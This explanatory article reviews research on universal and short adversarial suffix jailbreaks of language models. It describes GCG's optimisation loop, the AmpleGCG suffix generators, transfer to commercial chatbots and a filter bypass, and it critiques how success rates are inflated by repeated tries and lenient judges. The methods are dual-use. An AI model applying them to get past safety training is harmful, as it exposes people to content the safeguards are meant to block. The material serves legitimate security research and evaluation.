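# Universal and short adversarial attacks on large language models

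## What universal and short attacks are, and how success is counted

A universal adversarial attack on a language model is a fixed string of text that changes the model's behaviour when someone adds it to almost any input. It can make a chatbot comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, a classifier assign the wrong label, or a grading model pass a bad answer. The string may be gibberish or ordinary English, and it can be as short as one word, as in the 2019 experiments that opened this line of research. Researchers care about these strings as a security problem, because once one person finds a string, anyone can paste it. They also use them as a diagnostic, because they can learn something about the model in general from a string that works regardless of the input.

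Published success rates for such attacks range from about 2% to 100%. The attacks do vary in effectiveness, but some of the spread comes from differences in how researchers count success.

### Tokens, safety training and refusal

Language models read and write text as tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y after an input x is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

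p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so the first few words of an answer strongly affect the rest. The model tends to refuse after opening with an apology and to help after opening with "Sure".

Whether an attack succeeds can also depend on how the software picks each token, and a setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures it draws at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

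A model trained only on web text has not been taught to refuse harmful requests. Developers add safety training, in which example answers and human ratings push the model towards refusing. This makes apologies likely and "Sure" unlikely, but the model can still comply. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Companies may also filter the model's inputs and outputs, according to *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, Help Net Security's article on the International AI Safety Report. A researcher who downloads an open model and attacks it directly has only the trained refusal to overcome.

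### The 2019 triggers

Earlier attacks had usually targeted a single input. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) asked whether one attack could work on any input, and they called the strings that did so triggers. Their most striking result was on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Putting a single word in front of the second sentence cut accuracy on the entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. The words were everyday English, and one of them made a model label 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions.

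Accuracy fell much less on pairs that really were contradictions, by between 8 and 19 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues linked the triggers to biases that other researchers had already found in the dataset. The models had in effect learned to predict the label from certain words, and the search found those words.

One word was enough for that task. On film reviews, a three-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut it to 46% and ten words to 13%, so even these early attacks had a trade-off between length and strength. The triggers for GPT-2, an early text generator, were about four words long.

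Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger whose tokens minimise the average loss over a whole dataset of inputs, where a low loss means that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. They started from filler text, used the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the average loss most, swapped them in and repeated. Computing gradients requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, but the finished trigger can be used without it. On SNLI, they searched with two models and held out a third, which lost the most accuracy on entailment pairs.

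The models attacked were small networks, each trained for one task, and the numbers are now out of date, but the basic finding still holds. *FlipJev* (2026) covers models that return a decision on a document, with one universal suffix for each of nine datasets. Those suffixes flipped the decision on 114 of 264 documents not used in the search (43%), while a neutral note flipped none. A separate search for each document, with 2,000 queries per document, flipped only 32%. This is surprising because a tailored string should beat a general one, although each universal search could try up to 5,000 candidates.

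### Three properties that are easy to confuse

"Universal" and "transferable" often share a paper's title, and short strings get lumped in with both. These are separate claims about a string:

- It is **universal** if it works on many different requests to the same model.
- It is **transferable** if it works on models other than the one on which the attacker found it.
- It is **short** if it takes few tokens.

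Universality comes in degrees. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) defines J(s) as the probability that appending suffix s to a randomly drawn request produces a policy violation. A suffix with J(s) = 0.9 is close to universal in the everyday sense, but an attacker who has a few hundred suffixes with J(s) = 0.05 may not need one that is more universal.

The term "short" is also relative. The SNLI triggers were one word long, the standard length in jailbreak research is 20 tokens, and some experiments use up to 120.

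The two papers that come up most often in this area show that the meanings of "universal" and "short" vary. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) trained a language model that writes hundreds of suffixes for any request it receives. They call this generator universal, even though it tailors each suffix to one request. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained models on short suffixes to help them resist long ones, so "short" in the title describes the training.

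### The suffix objective and the GCG search

An adversarial suffix is a trigger that goes after the user's request. Most automated suffix attacks build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. Take a request x, a suffix s and an affirmative opening y, something like "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The search tries to

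minimise over s: −log p(y | x + s)

where x + s is the request with the suffix appended. The more probable the opening, the lower the loss.

The only harmful content in this objective is the restated request. The search only makes the model more likely to begin its answer as a helpful answer would, and the attacker relies on the model to continue that way. Zou and colleagues did not target a full answer because a harmful request has many possible answers, and targeting one would tie the suffix to a single request. They included the request in y because a suffix can make "Sure" alone more likely just by changing the subject. However, Liao and Sun found some suffixes that failed despite a low overall loss, because the model still began with a word of refusal.

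Solving the problem is the hard part. Tokens are discrete, so nobody can nudge a suffix slightly downhill, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ different suffixes of length 20. GCG gets round this with a loop:

1. Start from a filler suffix and compute the gradient of the loss at every suffix position. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each possible token swap would help.
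2. Shortlist the most promising swaps at each position.
3. Draw a batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists and run the model on each, which gives the true loss in place of the estimate.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss and go round again.

Running the model scores a swap exactly but takes a lot of compute, so the method first uses the gradient, a quick but unreliable guide, to choose which swaps to test. Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds with 512 swaps each, so one search scored about 256,000 candidates. The size of the search matters when interpreting a paper's results for "a single suffix".

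So far the suffix serves one request. To get a universal one, the attacker takes several requests x₁ to xₘ, each with its own affirmative opening, and adds up the losses:

minimise over s: −log p(y₁ | x₁ + s) − … − log p(yₘ | xₘ + s)

The loop stays the same except that it also sums the gradients, so it keeps a swap only if it helps across the set of requests. Zou and colleagues found that it worked better to start with one request and add the next only once the suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones. With 25 requests, they got a suffix that worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta. To look for a suffix that transfers to other models, an attacker can likewise add the losses of several models to the sum.

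The sum may not be necessary. According to *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a GCG suffix is "inherently universal and transferable" even when the search used one request and one model. If that is right, researchers have to test a string on new requests to learn whether it is universal, and separately on new models to learn whether it transfers, because they can't tell either from how the string was found.

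### How the number of tries changes the rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests on which an attack succeeds, under a stated number of tries and a stated judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it out for n requests with up to K answers each:

ASR = (number of requests for which at least one of the K answers passes the judge) / n

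The name "attack success rate" is misleading. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out, the rate is a fraction of goals, but most people would read it as a fraction of attacks. The per-suffix success rate, which is the fraction of single suffixes that succeed, can be far lower.

If a suffix works 5% of the time, its ASR with one try is 5%. If every try is independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − 0.95ᴷ, which is 40% for 10 tries, 92% for 50 and over 99.99% for 200. The ASR rises with the number of tries even though the suffix is no better. These figures are close to a real case. Liao and Sun's generator reached 99% on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 200 suffixes per request, about 11 of which worked.

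Comparing success rates with different K can be misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which GCG scored 31% and a rival method scored 89%. GCG got one answer per request, while the rival got 392 (eight samples under each of 49 settings) and was scored on the best of them. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds only 1% of the time counts as a success with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. As a control, they also sent plain requests with no attack to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, which scored 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same model and requests had scored 0.88. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the judges differed and quite a few of the 160 requests were barely harmful. Still, an attack that gets 50 tries per request ought to score higher than sending the plain request 50 times.

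### Why real tries are not independent

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ wrongly assumes that every request is equally hard and that each try is independent of the others.

Take unequal requests first. An average success rate of 5% might mean that each request gives way 5% of the time. It might also mean that 5% of requests always give way and the rest never do, in which case 200 tries still yield 5%. Real data sit in between, and the simple formula, fed with the average, overshoots whenever requests differ. Liao and Sun have a dramatic example. They kept every candidate from a GCG search on Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 192,000 per request, and tried them all. The attack succeeded on 16 of 100 test requests. Those that gave way did so for about 12,000 different suffixes on average, and the other 84 withstood everything. (The test set was hard on purpose: 56 of the requests were ones on which the same method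 had already failed.)

Different attack strings can also succeed on the same requests. Zou and colleagues tried four strings on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and counted a success if any of them worked. Three of the strings had individual success rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%. If those three were independent, at least one would have worked on about 65% of requests, but all four together succeeded on only 46.9%. The strings worked largely on the same requests, which is unsurprising because one of the four was the other three joined together.

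In the extreme case, the tries are effectively copies, because repeating a prompt at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer each time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports this fault in its own experiment, where a hundred supposed draws used one prompt at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, and differed only because of quirks in the serving software. It recommends counting how many distinct answers the tries produced.

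Randomness can also make an attack look more reliable than it is. The attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) keeps sending randomly altered versions of a request until one gets through. Text prompts that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time at temperature 1, so many of them had succeeded by chance. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts a request only if every try succeeds. Over ten tries, an attack that works 90% of the time scores 35% under this rule and practically 100% under the usual one, which requires only one success. The usual rule is enough to tell whether an attacker can get a harmful answer, but testing whether a string reliably switches off refusal requires the stricter one.

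A ranking of attacks after one try may not hold after many. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini trailed another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. In their model, the share of requests on which an attack has not succeeded after N tries falls as a power of N. This is much slower than the exponential fall expected if all requests were equally easy to break. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, but it also derives the curve's shape from differences between requests.

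### How a lenient judge inflates the rate

The judge of whether an answer counts as a success may be a person, a word list, a classifier or another language model. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, recalls that early studies often used the cheapest option, a word list, and counted any answer that did not begin with a stock refusal phrase as a success. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses a word list, with 30 phrases and a minimum length of ten characters, alongside a language-model judge, because the list costs nothing to run on some 215,000 answers.

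An answer can avoid all 30 phrases and still be useless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) paid five people to rate 1,361 answers to 17 kinds of jailbreak. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from a word list were on average 0.484 higher than the human scores, and the word list's ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.394). They argue that jailbreaks which get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so it gives vague or incoherent answers instead of refusing. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero and scores every other answer on how specific and convincing it is. Its scores were on average 0.012 higher than the human scores.

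Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG on three open models with 50 requests each and judged the results in three ways. The strict judge is a language model that follows the StrongREJECT instructions.

| Target model | Word list | Trained classifier | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 24% | 28% |

The success rate of an attack that translates requests into little-used languages fell much further, from 96.0% under the word list to 2.7% under the strict judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a gap for GCG, with success rates of 93.3% by refusal phrases and 62.6% by a GPT-4o judge on the same small model.

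Stricter judges make mistakes as well. Mu compared six against human labels, and the best of them wrongly passed 5.8% of the failed answers in one dataset. On a harder dataset, without outright refusals, about a third of the answers that the judge from JailbreakBench (a common benchmark) marked as successes were failures. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate for one try is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × a + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − a)

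The two error shares can vary from model to model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable, both at a = 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. They also suspect, but have not measured, that gibberish suffixes produce more of the strange, half-relevant answers that fool judges, which would inflate the measured success of suffix attacks in particular.

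False positives inflate ASR much more when each request gets many tries, because one wrong verdict is enough for a request to count as a success. If a model never complies and a judge wrongly passes 1% of its answers, the measured ASR after 200 independent tries per request is 87%. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. With one answer per request, the rate was zero under all three judges. With a hundred, it was 100% under the word list, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the strict judge, while an informal reading by hand put it at about 42%. The model did comply with many of the requests, but the word list gave more than double the rate found by hand.

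*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for judge errors by multiplying success rates, calculated as in published work, by the probability that a flagged answer is truly harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw score, a best-of-N method, had the lowest score after correction. The paper proposes continuing to sample after the first flagged answer and collecting several for each request, so that a single judge error does not decide the result.

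## Attack experiments on open models: from one suffix to a generator of suffixes

Before 2023, people wrote most successful chatbot jailbreaks by hand, and automated searches rarely worked. Zou and colleagues then introduced GCG, an automated search that succeeded more often. They also built AdvBench, a test set that many later suffix papers reuse. Half of it consists of harmful sentences, 16 tokens long on average, that the attacker must make the model output word for word. The other half consists of harmful requests, where the attacker succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply.

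They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot that learned from ChatGPT's answers and has much weaker safety training.

| Test | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful sentence, a separate search for each | 88% | 57% |
| Harmful request, a separate suffix for each | 99% | 56% |
| One universal suffix, on the 25 requests used in the search | 100% | 88% |
| The same universal suffix, on 100 new requests | 98% | 84% |

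An earlier method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way, but in each round it picks one position in the suffix and tests swaps only there. With the same number of candidates per round, its universal suffix worked on 35% of the new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, so this small difference in the search had a large effect on the success rate.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the universal suffix worked on 84% of requests that weren't used to find it, while suffixes tailored to single requests worked 56% of the time. Zou and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a search on one request can lower the loss in ways specific to that request's target sentence, whereas a search on 25 requests can only keep changes that make the model more compliant in general.

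"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" also looked for suffixes that transfer to other models. It ran two universal searches on a pair of Vicuna models and a third that added two models from another open family, Guanaco. It then tested the resulting suffixes on commercial chatbots, using 388 requests.

| String added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
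|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the above strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM 2 column is inflated compared with the others because Zou and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt from that model and counted a success if any of them complied. They suspect that the attack transferred best to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. In the run on four models, transfer success rose during the first half of the 500 rounds and then fell, although the loss did not go back up. The suffix was probably overfitting to the models used in the search. All the commercial models in the table are from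 2023, so the figures are only of historical interest.

### Why a low loss does not guarantee success

GCG tests hundreds of thousands of candidate suffixes and returns the one with the lowest loss. To check whether that is the right one to return, Liao and Sun plotted the loss of the candidates from one search on Llama-2-7B-Chat and marked which ones worked. Low-loss suffixes worked more often, but some of them failed, and many suffixes with a higher loss succeeded.

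To find out why, they took low-loss suffixes that had failed and fed the model the target answer one token at a time. The model ranked the next target token at or near the top at every position except the first. In a real attack nobody supplies that first token, so the model opens with something like "Sorry" and goes on to refuse.

A made-up example shows how the loss can hide this. Suppose the target answer has 20 tokens. With suffix A, the model gives the first token a probability of 2% and each later one 99%. With suffix B, it gives every token 80%. The losses are

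A: −ln 0.02 − 19 × ln 0.99 ≈ 4.1

B: −20 × ln 0.8 ≈ 4.5

GCG would choose A, even though the model would hardly ever start its answer with "Sure" when given A. With B, the model would start with "Sure" 80% of the time, and every time at temperature 0.

Liao and Sun tried to fix this by giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss, but still saw many failures of the same kind. They then kept every candidate the search had tested and tried them all on the model, rather than using the loss to choose one.

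On 30 random requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, testing the candidate suffixes saved during the search raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 20% (6 requests) to 77% (23 requests). On Vicuna-7B, the ASR rose from 93% to 100%. For universal suffixes, saving only the best candidate from each round was enough to raise the ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 23% to 83%. These gains came from giving the attacker many more tries, not from improving the search.

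Still, the experiment showed how many working suffixes a normal GCG run discards. For each request that was successfully attacked, about 12,000 suffixes worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat and about 46,000 on Vicuna-7B. Many of these are nearly identical, since the candidates within a round differ by only a token or two.

### Turning the discarded suffixes into a generator

Liao and Sun used the working suffixes as training data for their generator, AmpleGCG:

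1. They ran GCG separately on 445 AdvBench requests and kept all the candidates.
2. They discarded every suffix that failed, using a word list and a harmfulness classifier called Beaver-Cost. A suffix had to pass both.
3. They kept the 318 requests for which they had found working suffixes on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B.
4. For each of these requests, they picked up to 200 suffixes spread over the whole range of losses, to avoid near-copies. For Llama-2-7B-Chat this gave 58,111 pairs of a request and a suffix.
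5. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, the base model without chat training, to write the suffix when given the request.

The generator uses group beam search to produce many different suffixes for one request. The search builds the suffixes side by side and penalizes choosing a token that it has just used in another suffix.

The test set had 100 new requests. Liao and Sun took 56 of them from the 127 requests on which step 3 had found nothing for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and they had not used the other 44 before. In the table below, the share of tries that succeed is an average over all 100 requests. It equals the ASR times the number of working suffixes per broken request, divided by the number of tries.

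| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Tries per request | ASR | Working suffixes per broken request | Share of tries that succeed | Time for 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate searches | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| GCG, separate searches, all candidates | about 192,000 | 16% | about 12,000 | 1% | 122 hours |
| GCG, one universal suffix | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| GCG, all universal suffixes kept | 257 | 94% | 30.1 | 11.0% | 6 hours |
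| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 4.5 | 7.4% | 50 seconds |
| AmpleGCG | 100 | 93% | 6.9 | 6.4% | 3 minutes |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 11.0 | 5.5% | 6 minutes |
| AmpleGCG | 1,000 | 100% | 37.7 | 3.8% | 35 minutes |

The times understate how much computation the generator required, because they leave out building it. If 100 separate searches take 122 hours, the searches for the 445 training requests would have taken about 540 hours on the same graphics card. Once built, the generator produces 200 suffixes for a new request in about four seconds. The universal suffixes can also be reused. After the initial six hours, an attacker can paste them after any request without further computation.

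One universal suffix worked on 39% of the requests, less than half of the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for the same method on the same model. The harder test set explains part of the gap. The suffix worked on 15 of the 56 hard requests, so it must have worked on 24 of the other 44, or 55%. But in the earlier experiment with 30 random requests, a universal suffix worked on only 23%. The judges also differed. Each of these figures comes from a single string found by a randomised search, so luck may have played a large part.

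AmpleGCG broke 96% of the 56 hard requests with 100 suffixes per request, and all of them with 1,000. Liao and Sun think the generator learned how suffixes relate to requests. However, the 257 universal suffixes, which were not tailored to any particular request, broke 80% of the same 56. The separate searches may have failed on these requests because they got stuck, not because the requests were especially well defended. In that case, suffixes that worked on other requests would often work on these too.

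The separate searches, with all candidates kept, broke 77% of the 30 random requests but only 16 of the 44 others (36%). The difference is hard to explain, and Liao and Sun do not comment on it. The samples are small, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the ranking of the methods.

### What one generated suffix is worth

With 200 tries, AmpleGCG had the second-highest ASR in the table, but an attacker who picked one of its 200 suffixes at random would succeed only about 5.5% of the time. The single universal suffix succeeded 39% of the time, about seven times as often. Even the full set of 257 universal suffixes, which includes weak ones from early in the search, had twice the average success rate of AmpleGCG's suffixes.

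The generator makes up for this by producing more varied suffixes. The universal suffixes tended to fail on the same requests. If each of the 257 had an independent 11% chance of working on any request, the probability of all of them failing on a given request would be 0.89²⁵⁷, or about one in ten trillion, yet they all failed on six of the 100 requests. With the same number of tries, AmpleGCG failed on only one. Liao and Sun measured variety as the average number of edits needed to turn one suffix into another, which was 51 for the universal suffixes and 70 for 200 generated ones.

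The clearest evidence comes from a comparison that Liao and Sun ran for another purpose, to choose a method for drawing suffixes from the generator. They kept the generator and the number of tries (200) fixed and changed only the method.

| How the generator's suffixes were drawn | ASR | Working suffixes per broken request |
|---|---|---|
| Group beam search (rewards variety) | 99% | 11.0 |
| Ordinary beam search (most probable suffixes) | 94% | 32.0 |
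| Random sampling | 91% | 15.1 |

Ordinary beam search found almost three times as many working suffixes as group beam search, but it succeeded on fewer requests. It returns the suffixes to which the generator assigns the highest probability, and these work well on easy requests. Hard requests seem to need a less probable suffix, which the method never returns. Random sampling also produced little variety, with only 208 different suffixes in 1,000 draws.

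The low per-suffix rate matters most when the attacker gets few tries. If a company locks an account after one suspicious prompt, the universal suffix is far more likely to work. If tries were independent, ten generated suffixes would have about a 43% chance of at least one success, roughly what the universal suffix achieves in one try. Real tries are not independent, so the attacker would probably need more than ten. Someone attacking a downloaded model has no such limit and can try all 200.

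### In what sense the generator is universal

Liao and Sun call AmpleGCG "universal to any harmful queries". This means that, for most requests, the generator can write a batch of suffixes with at least one that works. Each suffix may be useless on other requests, so the claim differs from calling a single suffix universal.

The generator is universal in the sense that it can produce suffixes tailored to each request. Running GCG on each request in turn also does this, but the generator finds a working suffix in seconds, for requests outside its training data and without access to the target's gradients. Liao and Sun tested this on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests that are phrased as questions and cover different topics from AdvBench. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AmpleGCG succeeded on 90% of the requests with 100 suffixes and 99% with 200. The single universal GCG suffix succeeded on 39% again,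 and all 257 GCG suffixes together on 80%.

It is unclear how much tailoring the suffixes to each request contributes to AmpleGCG's success. Liao and Sun do not report the natural control, which would be to give each request the suffixes generated for a different one. If those worked nearly as well, AmpleGCG's success would come mainly from producing varied, broadly effective strings rather than from matching suffixes to requests.

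A developer who learns of a universal suffix can block that string, as Liao and Sun point out, but can't list in advance what a generator will write. A filter that rejects gibberish by detecting improbable text is more promising. It stopped every GCG suffix and every suffix from standard AmpleGCG. But with a modified AmpleGCG and 100 suffixes per request, Liao and Sun got past the filter on 80% of requests.

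### Transfer from open models to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

To attack commercial models, Liao and Sun trained another version of the generator on suffixes that had each broken two Vicuna and two Guanaco models. They tested it on 50 requests and judged the answers more strictly, adding another classifier, GPT-4 as a judge, and a manual check.

| Attack | Tries | GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
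|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one universal suffix | 1 | 6% | 12% | 0% |
| GCG, all universal suffixes kept | 140 | 28% | 56% | 2% |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 74% | 92% | 6% |
| AmpleGCG | 400 | 80% | 98% | 12% |
| AmpleGCG with an affirmative phrase added | 400 | 90% | 99% | 8% |

(With 50 requests, every rate should be a multiple of 2%, so the 99% can't be an exact count.)

The newer GPT-3.5 was easier to break than the older one. Liao and Sun suspect that OpenAI made the model less safe in improving its abilities, but two versions of one model are weak evidence for this. GPT-4 was much harder to break, and the attack succeeded on at most 6 of the 50 requests after 400 tries each.

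Between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, the attack transferred in only one direction. A generator trained on suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat broke Vicuna-7B on 57% of requests and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 87%, with 100 tries. A generator trained on suffixes for Vicuna-7B broke Mistral-7B-Instruct on 92% of requests but never broke Llama-2-7B-Chat. The likely reason is that Meta gave Llama-2-7B-Chat much more safety training. Suffixes that overcome this training also tend to work on models with weaker training, but suffixes that work on Vicuna-7B may not have had to overcome much safety training.

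### AmpleGCG-Plus

In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, published in October 2024, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) aimed to get the same success with fewer attempts. They tested three training choices, each on 50 requests with 100 suffixes per request.

They first tested whether pretraining on natural language helps a generator whose output is gibberish. A pretrained model reached an ASR of 93%, compared with 78% for a model with random initial weights. They then trained on all the working suffixes instead of up to 200 per request, which increased the data from about 58,000 pairs to 6.6 million and the ASR from 93% to 96%. Finally, they replaced Beaver-Cost with a stricter classifier from HarmBench, another jailbreak benchmark. This removed 1.6 million pairs, many of them cases in which the model had neither refused nor said anything harmful. Training on the smaller, cleaner set raised the ASR to 99%.

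For the main comparison, they used Liao and Sun's 100 test requests and required Beaver-Cost and the HarmBench classifier to agree.

| Tries per request | AmpleGCG | AmpleGCG-Plus | Working suffixes per request, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 90% | 4.8 and 7.1 |
| 200 | 90% | 95% | 7.0 and 10.3 |
| 400 | 93% | 97% | 11.1 and 15.6 |

These results also correct the original ones for AmpleGCG. Under the second judge, its ASR with 200 tries falls from 99% to 90%, and the number of suffixes that work falls from 11 to about 7 of the 200, a success rate of about 3.5% per suffix. For AmpleGCG-Plus, the per-suffix rate is about 5% with 200 tries and 7% with 100. Its suffixes are therefore stronger as well as more varied, but most of them still fail. "Fewer attempts" is also relative, as Kumar and colleagues report no results for fewer than 100 tries.

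On GPT-4, success with 200 tries rose from 6% to 12%, and to 22% with an affirmative phrase added. On GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest flagship at the time, it rose from 16% to 18%, a difference of one request out of 50.

Kumar and colleagues also attacked a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had protected with circuit breakers, a defence that trains the model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. The attack failed on all 100 test requests. They then tried all 520 requests in AdvBench, including some from the generator's training data, and succeeded on 10. In total, 65 suffixes worked out of 104,000 tries, or about one in 1,600. A suitable defence can therefore stop almost all attacks from a generator that breaks an ordinary model almost every time. The few successes still show that the defence has gaps, and 43 of the 65 successful suffixes were not in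 the training data.

### Repairing the loss

Other researchers went back to the search and tried to make a single suffix stronger. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, changed the loss in a way that addresses the first-token problem. If Lᵢ is the loss on the i-th token of the target answer, GCG minimises the plain average of the Lᵢ. Wang and Qi minimise a weighted average,

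w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ, where wᵢ = exp(Lᵢ/α) / (exp(L₁/α) + … + exp(Lₙ/α))

The weights add up to 1, and the tokens to which the model currently assigns the lowest probability get the most weight. The constant α controls how strongly the weights favor these tokens. In the made-up example above, suffix A looked slightly better than suffix B, with a plain average of 0.21 against 0.22. With α = 1, the weighted averages are 2.8 for A and 0.22 for B, so B looks much better. Liao and Sun fixed the extra weight on the first few tokens in advance, whereas this formula shifts it to whichever token is currently least likely.

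Wang and Qi also added a penalty on the word "I", because most refusals contain it ("I cannot", "I apologize"). On 200 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, their search succeeded on 99.5% and GCG on 66%. Their search needed 41 rounds on average, compared with 534 for GCG. Removing either change made it slower. However, the new suffixes push the model into a rigid format, such as a list of numbered steps, which Wang and Qi say may suit some requests poorly, such as those for code.

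They then took 100 suffixes, each from a search on a single request, and tried each one on 100 other requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. With the new loss, 30 of the suffixes worked on more than 80% of the other requests, compared with 9 for GCG's loss. A search on one request can therefore produce a nearly universal suffix by accident, although most searches do not. The test prompts also told the model to begin its answer with "Sure", which may explain some of the success.

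In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) replaced GCG's token swaps with a continuous search. Each position in the suffix starts as a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, with weights that add up to 1. The search follows the gradient to adjust the weights at every position at once, and finally keeps the token with the largest weight at each position. They tested the method on 200 requests from four test sets and judged success strictly. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 20.5% of requests, compared with 13.5% for GCG. A universal version, with one suffix for each test set, succeeded on 12.5%, measured on the same requests used in the search. They report limited success in transferring suffixes to GPT-4o-mini and several Claude models.

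Each paper's headline figure is hard to interpret without its GCG baseline, because the baselines differ widely. All the results below come from running GCG separately for each request on the same version of Llama 2.

| Source | Requests | What counts as a success | GCG's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 100 | The final suffix gets a reasonable attempt to comply | 56% |
| Liao and Sun | 30 | The lowest-loss suffix passes a word list and Beaver-Cost | 20% |
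| Wang and Qi | 200 | The current suffix works in any of up to 1,000 rounds, by a word list, a toxicity classifier and human checks | 66% |
| Biswas and colleagues | 200 | The answer passes a language-model judge and a high Beaver-Cost threshold | 13.5% |

The highest figure comes from the paper in which testing stopped at the first success, which in effect allows up to 1,000 tries, and the lowest comes from the paper with the strictest judges. A new method that scores 60% could therefore look much better or much worse than the baseline, depending on which figure is used.

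*Claudini* (2026) compares 33 earlier search methods more fairly by giving each the same compute and suffix length. It also finds that AI agents could write search methods that beat all 33.

### Many short searches or one long one

GCG uses all its rounds to improve one suffix. More rounds lower the loss, but Liao and Sun found that a lower loss does not necessarily make the attack more successful. In an extreme case from *Snare* (2026), extending GCG from 1,000 to 4,000 rounds against the paper's proposed defence lowered the average loss slightly, but the ASR stayed at 0%.

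Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, divided the usual budget of 500 rounds differently. They ran ten separate searches of 30 rounds each, then continued the four most promising suffixes for 50 rounds each (10 × 30 + 4 × 50 = 500). They chose one suffix from the 14 they had collected, so the method still gets only one try per request.

Xiao and colleagues also changed how they selected suffixes. They first ruled out those that reached a low loss on too few of the 20 training requests, then ranked the rest by a mix of the average loss over all the requests and the average over the hardest half. The overall average alone can look good because the loss on easy requests is very low, even if the loss on hard ones has barely fallen.

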